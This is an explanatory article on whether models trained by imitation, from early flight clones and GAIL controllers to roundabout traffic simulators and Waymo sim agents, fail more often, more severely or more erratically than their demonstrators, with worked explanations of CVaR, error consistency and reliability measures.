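# Do models trained to imitate people fail more erratically than the people they learned from?

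## What it means to fail like a human, and how imitation training works

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns a task from records of a person or program doing it. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as judging how hard to brake behind a bus. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces its uses from early self-driving cars and helicopter flight to robots and game-playing programs, and treats text generation by language models as another case. The demonstrator is the person, group or program whose behaviour is recorded. The imitator is the model trained to reproduce that behaviour, without being rewarded for results.

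Training a model to imitate people does not guarantee that it will make roughly the same mistakes at roughly the same rate. A model can match the average performance of the people it imitates and still differ from them in how often it fails, how badly, on which cases, and how consistently when the same case comes up again. These properties make up an agent's failure profile. For example, a van driver who scrapes a kerb every week may cost their employer as much over ten years as one who has a single serious crash, but an employer would not regard the two drivers as interchangeable.

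### Behavioural cloning, step by step

The simplest imitation method is behavioural cloning. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model, choose a measure of error, and adjust the model until the error is small.

Take a car. Somebody drives it while a computer logs, many times a second, what the cameras registered and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. Each logged moment becomes one training example. The situation is the input, and the driver's action is the label, meaning the answer that counts as correct. The model (usually a neural network) takes in a situation and puts out a probability for each possible action. A number called the loss then measures how far the model's outputs lie from the labels. In the form that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give for models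 of this kind, it amounts to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the demonstrator did in it, $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the model gave to that action, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. An example to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One to which it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ little by little to bring the average down. It is one average over everything in the log, so a near-collision that fills twenty moments out of a million hardly moves it.

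This procedure uses whatever the driver did as the label, wise or not, and takes no account of the outcome. Foster and colleagues emphasize that the demonstrator in their analysis need not be any good.

The model doesn't drive during training. It drives in a rollout, a run in which its own actions affect what it sees next. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows a car slightly too far left, and the log may contain few examples of that. Such a gap between the situations in the training data and those the model meets in use is called distribution shift. Over a long run, small deviations can lead to further deviations, which is called compounding error.

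The loss and the rollout measure different things, and one can worsen while the other improves. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones on simulated robot-arm tasks and tracked both the loss on demonstrations held back from training and the success rate in rollouts. On both tasks in this experiment, the held-back loss reached its minimum and then kept growing, which normally signals that a model is memorising its data. Yet success generally did not fall, and it finished well above its level when the loss was lowest. The choice of loss may be part of the explanation, since the plain squared distance between the model's actions and the recorded ones tracked success better, though it too levelled off while success was still rising. The demonstrators were scripts written to move somewhat as people do, so the result is about the method and is not direct evidence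 about human error. It does mean that a low loss is poor evidence of how an imitator will behave, and even poorer evidence of how it will fail.

### The same procedure on text

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the example answers. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action, and the token in the example answer as the label. In an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the model is given "The quick brown fox", and training raises the probability of "jumps" among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The next training example is "The quick brown fox jumps" with the label "over". The model's original training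 on web text used the same calculation on far more data of lower quality.

For a language model, a rollout means writing an answer one token at a time, choosing each token based on the text before it. In training, the preceding text always came from the demonstrator, but as the model writes an answer, more and more of that text is its own. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that behaviour that looks robust when the model continues carefully chosen text may be brittle when it has to continue its own.

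In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own actions or answers, a reward score rates them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as learning from prompts paired with expert answers, and reinforcement learning as updating the model from its own output. A model that makes a mistake during reinforcement learning therefore gets a low score for it, while a cloned model gets no such signal because it doesn't act on its own during training.

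Developers usually fine-tune a language model on demonstrations first and then apply reinforcement learning, so researchers cannot attribute a failure in the finished model to imitation unless they also test the version from before reinforcement learning. The demonstrations also often come from other language models instead of people, and Jiang and colleagues describe a continuing shift towards such data. A model fine-tuned on it may fail differently from a human because no human wrote the answers it learned from.

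### What "erratic" means

In everyday use, "erratic" can mean that failures are occasionally very bad, that they happen where nobody expects them, or that they come and go for no visible reason. An agent can have one of these problems without the others, so each needs its own measure.

The worst failures are in the tail of the distribution of outcomes, where outcomes are rare and severe. The standard measure of the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average damage across a fixed share of the worst outcomes. Suppose two drivers each make 100 trips. One causes 1 unit of damage on every trip, while the other causes 100 units on a single trip and none on the rest. Both average 1 unit per trip, but CVaR over the worst 1% of trips is 1 for the first driver and 100 for the second. CVaR also depends on the share chosen. Over the worst 10% of trips, the second driver's CVaR falls to 10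 because the average includes nine harmless trips, and over all 100 trips, CVaR equals the ordinary average.

For a random cost $Z$ and a confidence level $\alpha$ (0.99 when the worst 1% is of interest), Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, write

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The first driver's minimum is at $\nu = 1$, where no cost exceeds $\nu$ and the result is 1. For the second driver, any $\nu$ from 0 to 100 gives $\nu + 100 \times 0.01 \times (100-\nu)$, which is 100. (The same paper offers a shorthand, the average of all costs at or above the 99% threshold. That works for smoothly spread costs and fails here: the second driver's threshold is 0, every trip is at or above it, and the shorthand returns 1.)

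CVaR takes no account of where the failures happen. For that there is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare human vision with image-recognition networks. Two agents respond to the same cases, and each response counts as right or wrong. The observed agreement $c_{obs}$ is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement arises by luck, because two agents who are nearly always right will nearly always agree. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and no connection between their errors, the expected agreement is

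$$c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency is the part of the possible agreement beyond luck that actually occurs, a quantity known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Say a person and a model each get 90 of the same 100 cases right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If five of their ten errors fall on the same cases, both are wrong on 5 and both are right on 85, so the observed agreement is 0.90 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. With accuracy still at 90%, kappa is 0 if only one error coincides and 1 if all ten do. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies match, a kappa of 0.44 is what would result if the model copied the person's result on 44% of cases and responded independently on the rest.

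People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a model need not reach a kappa of 1 to count as "human-like". On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.331 between human observers, against 0.068 between the observers and ResNet-50, a widely used network. ResNet-50 is a poor stand-in for an imitator because it was trained on labelled photographs and not on the observers' responses, but the kappa between humans is still a useful benchmark.

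The remaining complaint is about scatter, where the same agent succeeds on an input one time and fails on it the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. To separate them, they run each task several times, take its success rate $p$, compute $(2p-1)^2$, and average the result over tasks. An agent with 90% accuracy scores 1 if it always passes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, but 0.64 if it fails every task a tenth of the time. They keep severity out of the overall reliability score, arguing that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

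*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias (being wrong in the same way every time) and variance (being wrong in different ways), generally using at least 30 samples per question. It defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so error-incoherence can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance falls from 2 to 1, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The study compared models with correct answers and had no human demonstrator for comparison, so high error-incoherence does not mean that a model is more erratic than a person.

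### Two opposite expectations

One hypothesis is that imitation removes occasional human slips. Suppose a tired driver brakes correctly at a certain kind of junction 95 times out of 100 and brakes late the other five. A model that has learned these frequencies and always takes the most probable action brakes correctly every time. Pooling many drivers should help further, provided that they slip in different places. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models, claims instead that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator. That is true of what the demonstrator does not know, but much less obviously true of occasional lapses, which the demonstrator would not repeat on a better day. Whether imitation removes these lapses also depends on how the model picks its actions, because a model that draws at random from the frequencies it has learned will brake late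 five times in 100, just like the driver. Imitation also does not remove a mistake that most drivers make in the same place, because training rewards the model for reproducing it.

The rival hypothesis is that imitation adds failures no human would make. Distribution shift is one cause, but a model can also fail this way in familiar situations. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that some demonstrators pick up by the handle and others by the rim. A model that averages the two actions reaches for a point between them and may grasp neither, even though every demonstration it learned from was sound.

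Both hypotheses can be true of the same model. It might make fewer small errors than its demonstrator but occasionally make a far worse one. These effects could cancel out in an average, which would make them especially hard to detect from an ordinary performance score.

### What a fair test needs

To tell these possibilities apart, a study has to test the human and the imitator on the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues require identical stimuli for computing error consistency. In a rollout, only the starting point can be matched, because the two runs diverge after the first different action. We would learn little from comparing a model's failures on hand-picked difficult scenes with the accident rate of drivers in general.

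The human failure rate also has to be measured, and the demonstrations are often a poor source for it. The data-generation system MimicGen, for example, keeps only successful runs for cloning, according to Gao and colleagues, so a failure rate computed from those runs would always be zero. Replacing the person with a program makes measurement easy, but Park and Levine report that earlier scripted demonstrators moved unlike people, often pushing their controls to the limit, and that clones of them did not consistently reproduce problems seen with human data.

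The imitator and the person must also have the same average performance. An imitator that is worse overall will usually have a worse tail as well, so a worse tail alone doesn't show that it drives more erratically. Unequal accuracies also distort error consistency. If a person gets 90% of cases right and a model 70%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.41, even when the model fails on every case the person fails. Kappa is zero if only one of them makes no errors, and undefined if neither makes any.

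Finally, measuring failures takes many trials, especially when they are rare. A driver with a 1% chance of crashing on each trip has about a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash, and it takes roughly 300 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Telling a 1% crash rate from a 2% rate takes around 2,300 trips per driver, by the usual standards of statistical significance and power. Measuring error consistency also takes a lot of data. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, 400 trials still left a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between humans and machines that earlier work had reported. When they recalculated published comparisons with proper intervals, the general difference between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models did not.

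## Simulated control: clones of human operators and of trained controllers

The first behavioural clones copied people operating simulated machines. In simulation, a crash does no damage and a clone can attempt the same task as its trainer. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, credits the first demonstration to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie, who in 1990 cloned the skill of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

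Two years later Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie moved on to flight. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along the same route, from take-off through two turns to landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 control actions. The team built a separate clone for each pilot because pilots can fly the same route in different ways, for example by holding altitude with the throttle or with the elevators. A learning program called C4.5 turned each pilot's log into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. Under one take-off rule, once the plane is moving, the clone pulls the stick back hard until the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon. C4.5 prunes its trees by cutting off branches that rest on too few examples. The researchers increased the pruning until a tree could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest one that could.

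### The clean-up effect

The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly. A human pilot's log contains stray movements caused by inattention, and further movements to correct them. Sammut attributes the smoothness to pruning, which he says removed these movements and left the pilot's usual response to each kind of situation. When a clone outperforms the person it learned from, researchers call this the clean-up effect. Urbančič and Bratko saw it in 1994 in clones of people operating a simulated container crane, where the difficulty is setting down a load that swings on its rope.

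Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, compared the accuracy of clones with that of the pilot they imitated. One of the authors flew 90 left turns in a simulated F-16 fighter, each with randomly chosen targets for altitude, bank angle and final heading. Half of the flights served as training data. On the other half, the best clone had smaller average errors than the pilot: 14 feet against 21 in altitude, 104 feet per minute against 194 in climb rate, and 0.4 degrees against 0.71 in bank angle. A second clone, made with C4.5, completed all 90 turns and was more accurate than the pilot on climb rate and bank angle, but less accurate on altitude, at 34 feet.

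This is close to a fair test, because the clones flew the same missions as the human pilot they learned from and, on average, did as well or better. But the comparison covers only averages. The pilot stayed within 100 feet of the target altitude on every recorded flight, and the published results do not give the clones' largest deviations. The researchers also built a good deal into the clones, including the target values and a strategy of making small successive corrections, so some of the improvement may have come from these additions rather than from the pilot's log.

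The effect was also less regular than its name suggests. Bratko had reviewed this research with Urbančič and Sammut two years before writing, in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997), that the effect had been "occasionally observed" in every domain. In one of Bratko's own examples, a student learned to balance a simulated pole by pushing the cart left or right, and then trained a clone on two ten-second recordings of the task. The clone balanced the pole rather well but not smoothly, reversing the direction of its push about five times as often as the student did. The student had also made the two recordings with special care, so the data left out any mistakes made during practice.

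### Brittleness

According to Sammut, neither the flight clones nor the crane clones could handle much variation in the starting conditions, or disturbances along the way. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, write that a clone "can fail entirely" in a situation outside the range of its training data. Another weakness, according to Bratko, is that training on a given log might not produce a working clone at all.

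The demonstrations were part of the cause. In still air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do, so the log contains few examples of getting back on course. In 1994 Arentz had people fly in a simulator with random disturbances such as turbulence, and the clones trained on those flights coped with varied conditions. Bain and Sammut also point to a deeper cause, the lack of any representation of the goal. A clone of this kind links situations directly to actions, so it cannot work out a new way to reach the goal. Pruning may have made matters worse, because a branch based on few examples could reflect either a mistake or a rare but necessary recovery, and the procedure cannot distinguish them.

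Camacho and Brazdil trained a third kind of clone that used linear equations to decide how far to move the controls. Its errors on held-out data were about the same as those of their best clone, and slightly smaller on some measures, but they could not get it to complete all 90 turns. They attribute this mainly to the equations, which can extrapolate to very large control movements that destabilise the aircraft.

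The evidence that these clones made fewer small errors than people is stronger than the evidence that they made more catastrophic ones. Sammut describes how the clones broke down under disturbances but doesn't give the trainers' failure rate under the same disturbances. People could evidently fly in Arentz's turbulence, because their flights became the training data, but we don't know how often they would have crashed.

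### Comparing the tails directly

In 2017 Santara and colleagues measured the tails of both the demonstrators and their imitators. The demonstrators were neural networks that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning to control five simulated bodies: an arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a two-legged walker and a humanoid.

The imitators learned by a method that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had introduced, known as GAIL. It trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, looks at a situation and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the imitator and not from the demonstrator. The other is the imitator, which acts in the simulator and adjusts its behaviour to make the discriminator's job harder. In symbols, GAIL looks for

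$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-H(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the imitator, $\pi_E$ the demonstrator, $D(s,a)$ the discriminator's estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $H(\pi)$ a term that favours some randomness in the imitator's actions. GAIL uses reinforcement learning, but the reward is for resembling the demonstrator and takes no account of success at the task. Unlike a behavioural clone, a GAIL imitator meets the consequences of its own actions during training.

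Santara and colleagues ran each agent 50 times per task and computed CVaR over the worst 10% of runs. They also reported the 90th percentile, the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so more negative numbers are better. RAIL is their modified method.

| Task | 90th percentile, demonstrator | 90th percentile, GAIL | CVaR, demonstrator | CVaR, GAIL | CVaR, RAIL |
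|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.88 | 9.55 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL's tail was worse than the demonstrator's on four of the five tasks, and better on Walker.

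RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning) adds one term to the GAIL objective, a constant times the CVaR of the imitator's runs, again over the worst 10%. The true cost of a run isn't available during training, so RAIL computes the cost from the discriminator's output. The added term therefore puts extra weight on the runs that least resemble the demonstrator's. RAIL had a better CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks, and a better one than the demonstrator on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, though by only about 1% on Humanoid. The comparison favours RAIL somewhat, because the researchers tuned the constant for each task with a rough search but used Ho and Ermon's published settings for GAIL.

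### How much the numbers can bear

This experiment shows that an imitator can have a worse tail than its demonstrator on the same task. No human took part, so it cannot show that imitators of people have worse tails than people. It is harder to say whether the experiment shows a worse tail for agents with equal averages, because Santara and colleagues plot the average cost of GAIL and RAIL during training but do not tabulate final averages beside the demonstrator's.

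On Humanoid, GAIL's CVaR, the average over its worst tenth of runs, is 3,293 worse than the demonstrator's, which by itself makes GAIL's overall average 329 worse. For the overall averages to match, GAIL would have had to beat the demonstrator by an average of about 366 on the other 45 runs. That is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect it of an imitator.

On all four tasks where GAIL had a worse CVaR than the demonstrator, its 90th percentile was also much worse, so the poor results were not confined to one or two extreme runs. On Walker, the only task where the 90th percentiles nearly matched, GAIL had the better tail. Santara and colleagues note that GAIL's costs on Reacher show no heavy tail, which is another reason to doubt that task as an example. GAIL's CVaR there was double the demonstrator's, but probably because its runs were worse or more variable in general.

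The samples are also small. The worst 10% of 50 runs is five runs, so one run can change the result a lot. If a single Walker run had ended with a cost near zero instead of GAIL's usual −5,300 or so, CVaR would have changed by about 1,060. The whole gap between GAIL and the demonstrator on that task is 1,049, so GAIL's only win could be due to a single fall. The four losses are also uncertain, because the difference between three failures in 50 runs and six in 50 could easily be chance, and the published figures have no confidence intervals. The best evidence for the losses comes from larger samples of 250 runs on Hopper and Humanoid, in which GAIL again had the heavier tail.

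The experiment is decent evidence that GAIL imitators failed badly more often than their demonstrators on at least those two tasks, but poor evidence that they did so while matching the demonstrators' average performance.

### What GAIL leaves unmatched

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with rare, very costly runs. GAIL trains a policy to match how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation. A perfect match guarantees the same average cost, because the average is the sum of each frequency times the cost of that action. How often very costly runs occur also depends on whether the costly actions fall in the same run, so it can differ even when the average matches.

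A hypothetical driver passes two junctions on every trip and is careless at exactly one of them, each equally often. An imitator with no memory that is careless half the time at each junction matches the driver's frequency at each junction and the average of one careless crossing per trip. But it is careless at both junctions on a quarter of its trips and at neither on another quarter. Its CVaR, the average number of careless crossings over the worst quarter of trips, is 2, compared with 1 for the driver.

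That example requires a demonstrator with a memory, and the networks that Santara and colleagues used had none. If a demonstrator responds only to the current situation, an imitator that matches its frequencies perfectly will behave identically and so have the same tail. The worse tails in their experiment must therefore have come from imperfect matching or from chance. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) warn in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that imperfect matching can be enough, because the gap in CVaR may remain large even after training has minimised the distance between the two sets of frequencies.

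Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that an imitator should instead match the demonstrator's whole distribution of results. If the two distributions are within $\epsilon$ of each other, their averages differ by at most $\epsilon$, but their averages over the worst 10% of results (CVaR) can differ by up to $10\epsilon$, and over the worst 1% by up to $100\epsilon$. They criticise RAIL for matching too little of the distribution and for producing imitators without memory. They also prove that even in some three-step tasks with a total reward between 0 and 3, no memoryless imitator's distribution can be closer than 0.5 to that of a demonstrator that takes the past into account.

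People take the past into account. Two of the students in Bratko's pole-balancing study tried to program their own way of balancing the pole, and every version failed. They said one difficulty was that the program could use only the current readings, while they had relied on how long a reading had been moving in the same direction.

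## Traffic simulators trained on recorded human driving

Companies that build self-driving cars test them in simulated traffic, where the other vehicles have to drive the way people do. Some developers train imitators to control those vehicles, using recordings of real traffic. These imitators allow a fairer test than clones of pilots or of trained controllers, because the demonstrators are ordinary people and there are public records of how often people crash.

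The human crash rate depends heavily on the road and on what counts as a crash. *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) cites federal statistics for an average of about one crash per million miles in the United States. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites about two police-reported crashes per million miles (one per 800,000 km), and about 65 crashes per million miles in San Francisco (one per 24,800 km). The roundabout that Yan and colleagues studied had about 195 crashes per million miles (1.21 per 10,000 km). A simulator of that roundabout could therefore crash a hundred times as often as the average American driver and still crash less often than the real drivers there.

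### A roundabout in Ann Arbor

The roundabout, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, has two lanes and heavy traffic, and its crash rate ranked fourth in the state. Roadside sensors recorded the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. NeuralNDE, the simulator built from these recordings, was trained on a very small part of them. In *Modeling Naturalistic Driving Environment with High-Resolution Trajectory Data*, Feng, Yan and Liu (2023) report using seven hours from one Sunday in May 2021, with around 17,000 road users. They left out moments with pedestrians, cyclists or trailers, which were too rare to learn from.

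NeuralNDE uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and treats each vehicle much as a language model treats a token. It handles up to 32 vehicles at once. The network takes in each vehicle's position and heading over the last two seconds and outputs a probability distribution over where each vehicle will be next. The distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, and the network estimates its centre and width at each step. The simulator draws a position for every vehicle, moves them all, and feeds the new positions back into the network 0.4 seconds later. Yan and colleagues trained the network mostly by behavioural cloning, but added a discriminator like the one in GAIL to penalise movements that were easy to tell from real ones.

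Each simulation started with two seconds of recorded traffic and ran for an hour or until the first crash, for a total of about 15,000 simulated hours. Ordinary driving closely matched the recordings in speeds, distances between vehicles, and the gaps at which drivers waiting to enter gave way. SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written driving rules, did much worse on all three.

Those results come from the finished system, which includes safety corrections. Yan and colleagues report that without those corrections, the learned model still matched normal driving, but its crash rate could be unrealistically high and its mix of crash types could be wrong.

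They blame the rarity of dangerous situations in the data. Seven hours is too short to expect even one crash. If each of the 17,000 road users travelled 200 metres, they covered 3,400 km in total, and at the roundabout's real crash rate that distance produces 0.4 crashes on average. The model's crashes were therefore probably not copies of human ones. Vehicles in a roundabout pass within a few metres of each other, so a small error in an ordinary manoeuvre can cause a collision. Training also treated the vehicles' next moves as independent of one another, given what had already happened, so two cars heading for the same gap could each sample a move that would have been safe if the other had held back.

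### Correcting the crash rate

Yan and colleagues dealt with the excess crashes by adding two components that act while the simulation runs. At each step, the simulator checks whether any two vehicles would overlap in the positions it has just drawn. If none would, the vehicles move to those positions. If two would, the conflict critic identifies the type of crash, such as rear-end or sideswipe, and accepts it with a probability set for that type. An accepted crash goes ahead and ends the run. Otherwise, a second neural network, the safety mapping network, shifts the vehicles to nearby positions where they don't touch.

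The safety mapping network learned from a formula's corrections, not from human driving. The researchers generated random arrangements of cars, and wherever two overlapped, the formula pushed them apart along the directions they were facing, as if one had braked or the other had sped up. So in the last 0.4 seconds before a collision, the simulated drivers usually follow a geometric rule rather than human examples. Yan and colleagues write that this network reduced the error in the crash rate "by several orders of magnitude". For scale, a rate 1,000 times the real one would mean a crash about every 8 km.

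That leaves the acceptance probabilities, which the team set by trial and correction. They began with a guess $p_1$ for all types of crash, ran the simulator, measured its crash rate $c_1$, and updated the guess with

$$p_{i+1} = p_i\,\frac{c_{\text{real}}}{c_i}$$

where $c_{\text{real}}$ is the roundabout's known crash rate. Suppose the critic accepts 1% of predicted crashes and the simulator has 12.1 crashes per 10,000 km. That is ten times too many, so in the next round the critic accepts 0.1%. The team repeated this until the two rates agreed, and then adjusted the probability for each type of crash $j$:

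$$p(j) = p\,\frac{\text{share of type } j \text{ among real crashes}}{\text{share of type } j \text{ among simulated crashes}}$$

For example, if rear-end collisions made up 40% of real crashes but only 20% of simulated ones, the critic would accept them twice as often.

After calibration, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, against 1.21 at the real roundabout. The rates match because the calibration used the crash records. The same procedure would have brought almost any model that crashed too often to the same figure, so the match is not evidence that NeuralNDE learned the human crash rate from the recorded trajectories. Crash severity and near misses are more informative because the calibration did not target them. Yan and colleagues report that both were close to reality, which suggests that the model had learned realistic speeds and gaps, though severity also depends on the mix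 of crash types.

It is unclear how well the calibration would hold under other conditions. Yan and colleagues suggest using NeuralNDE to estimate how safe a road would be with more or less traffic, but they fitted the acceptance probabilities to records from a single roundabout. They also trained the system on a German roundabout, where they checked only normal driving, and on a small road network, where they compared speeds, distances and near misses but not crash rates. The training data for the road network came from SUMO, a traffic simulator, so that test involved no human driving.

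The uncorrected model is close to a fair test of whether imitators of people crash more than people do. It learned from human drivers, its ordinary driving matched theirs, and the human crash rate came from the same roundabout. However, the crash records cover several years, while the training data covers part of one Sunday. The simulator also counts any overlap between two vehicles as a crash, while a light touch between real cars may never appear in a police report. These differences could explain a modest gap in crash rates, but hardly one of several orders of magnitude.

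In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, warn that even a simulator with realistic driving may not have crashes at the real frequency. Their newer method gives simulated drivers human-like lapses, instead of filtering the crashes that a model predicts. At any step, a vehicle may begin to ignore one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The researchers start from studies of crash causes, which attribute about 41% of crashes to failures of recognition and 33% to bad decisions. They then scale the probability of each kind of error up or down, by at most a factor of two per round, until the simulated mix of crashes resembles the real one. The resulting crashes have more plausible causes than NeuralNDE's, but their frequency still comes from crash records.

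### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Evidence on a wider range of roads comes from a public contest run by Waymo, a self-driving car company. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the task, in which entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the range of behaviour in the entrant's simulations. Montali and colleagues point out that a collision rate alone cannot measure realism, because agents that never move can have a rate of zero.

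The leading entries in 2024 collided far more often than people do. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the agents in the top two collided in 5–6% of scenes and went off the road in 6–12%, while the recorded humans rarely or never did either. If an eight-second scene contains 50 vehicles that each travel 100 metres, they drive 5 km in total. Even at the San Francisco crash rate, people would crash in about one such scene in 5,000, or 0.02%. The imitators' rate is at least 250 times that.

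Most of these collisions can be avoided. Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, without copying human actions. They rewarded the agents for reaching a destination and penalized them for colliding or leaving the road. On 10,000 new scenes, an average of 0.44% of the agents in a scene collided. That figure is not strictly comparable with the imitators' because it is a percentage of agents rather than scenes, and because the simulator removed each agent once it arrived.

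A more serious problem with the comparison with people is that the recordings themselves contain collisions. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined 5,000 Waymo scenes and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and a departure from the road in 16.3%. She concludes that these collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the dataset shows ordinary driving. An imitator trained on such data may learn that vehicles sometimes overlap. Part of the 5–6% could therefore be accurate copying of bad measurements, and the published rates don't show how much.

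The scoring gives entrants little reason to fix this. Cornelisse took the recorded human trajectories, deleted every collision and every departure from the road, and scored the result. It got 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36. The score also ignores how many times an agent collides within one simulation, so a single brief contact lowers it as much as ten collisions. In a cleaned dataset, adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations of a scene lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding many collisions to just one of the 32 barely changed it.

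More recent scores cannot be converted into collision rates because they combine collisions with speed, acceleration and other measures. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party copy of the results, lists a best score of 78.58 out of 100 from September 2025 and a best January 2026 entry of 78.51. Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the rules have changed. In 2024 Waymo began to treat vehicles as capsules instead of boxes when checking for collisions, and the 2025 version of the score on Waymo's leaderboard added traffic-light violations.

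### Simulated drivers that crash too rarely

Simulators can also err in the other direction. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. The networks gave a best guess and a standard deviation, a measure of how far the real acceleration was likely to be from that guess. Simulating traffic from these predictions also requires choosing the shape of the distribution around the guess. With a Gaussian, the usual choice, fewer than one in a million accelerations should lie more than five standard deviations from the guess.

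Real driving was much less regular. Averaged over the study's recordings of human-driven and autonomous vehicles, deviations of that size were about 71,000 times as common as the Gaussian predicted. Chen and colleagues found that another curve, which they call a shifted power law, fitted much better. If $s$ is the size of a deviation, counted in predicted standard deviations, then the probability of a larger one is

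$$P(|\sigma|>s)=\left(1+\frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

where $\sigma$ is the deviation that actually occurs, $a$ is a positive number that sets the scale, and $k$ is a negative number that sets how slowly the tail thins out. The observed number of deviations beyond five was, on average, 0.88 times what this formula predicted.

The Gaussian probably failed partly because the networks predicted too narrow a spread. With $a$ fixed at 5, the average $k$ for human drivers was about −0.21, which puts 3.7% of deviations beyond five predicted standard deviations. For deviations that large to be so common, the predicted standard deviations must have been too small, and the fitted curve implies that the true standard deviation was about 2.2 times the predicted one. A Gaussian with this corrected width would put 2.3% of deviations beyond the same point, which would remove most of the discrepancy there.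 The shape matters much more further out. The power law puts about one deviation in 700 beyond 15 predicted standard deviations, while the wider Gaussian puts fewer than one in 100 billion there.

Chen and colleagues then simulated highway traffic with both curves, using recordings of human drivers in Germany. The Gaussian version had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, compared with about 70 expected at the benchmark rate of two per million miles. The power-law version had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which did not differ significantly from the benchmark. Unlike NeuralNDE's crash rate, this one was a prediction, because the researchers fitted the curve to recorded movements and made no later correction.

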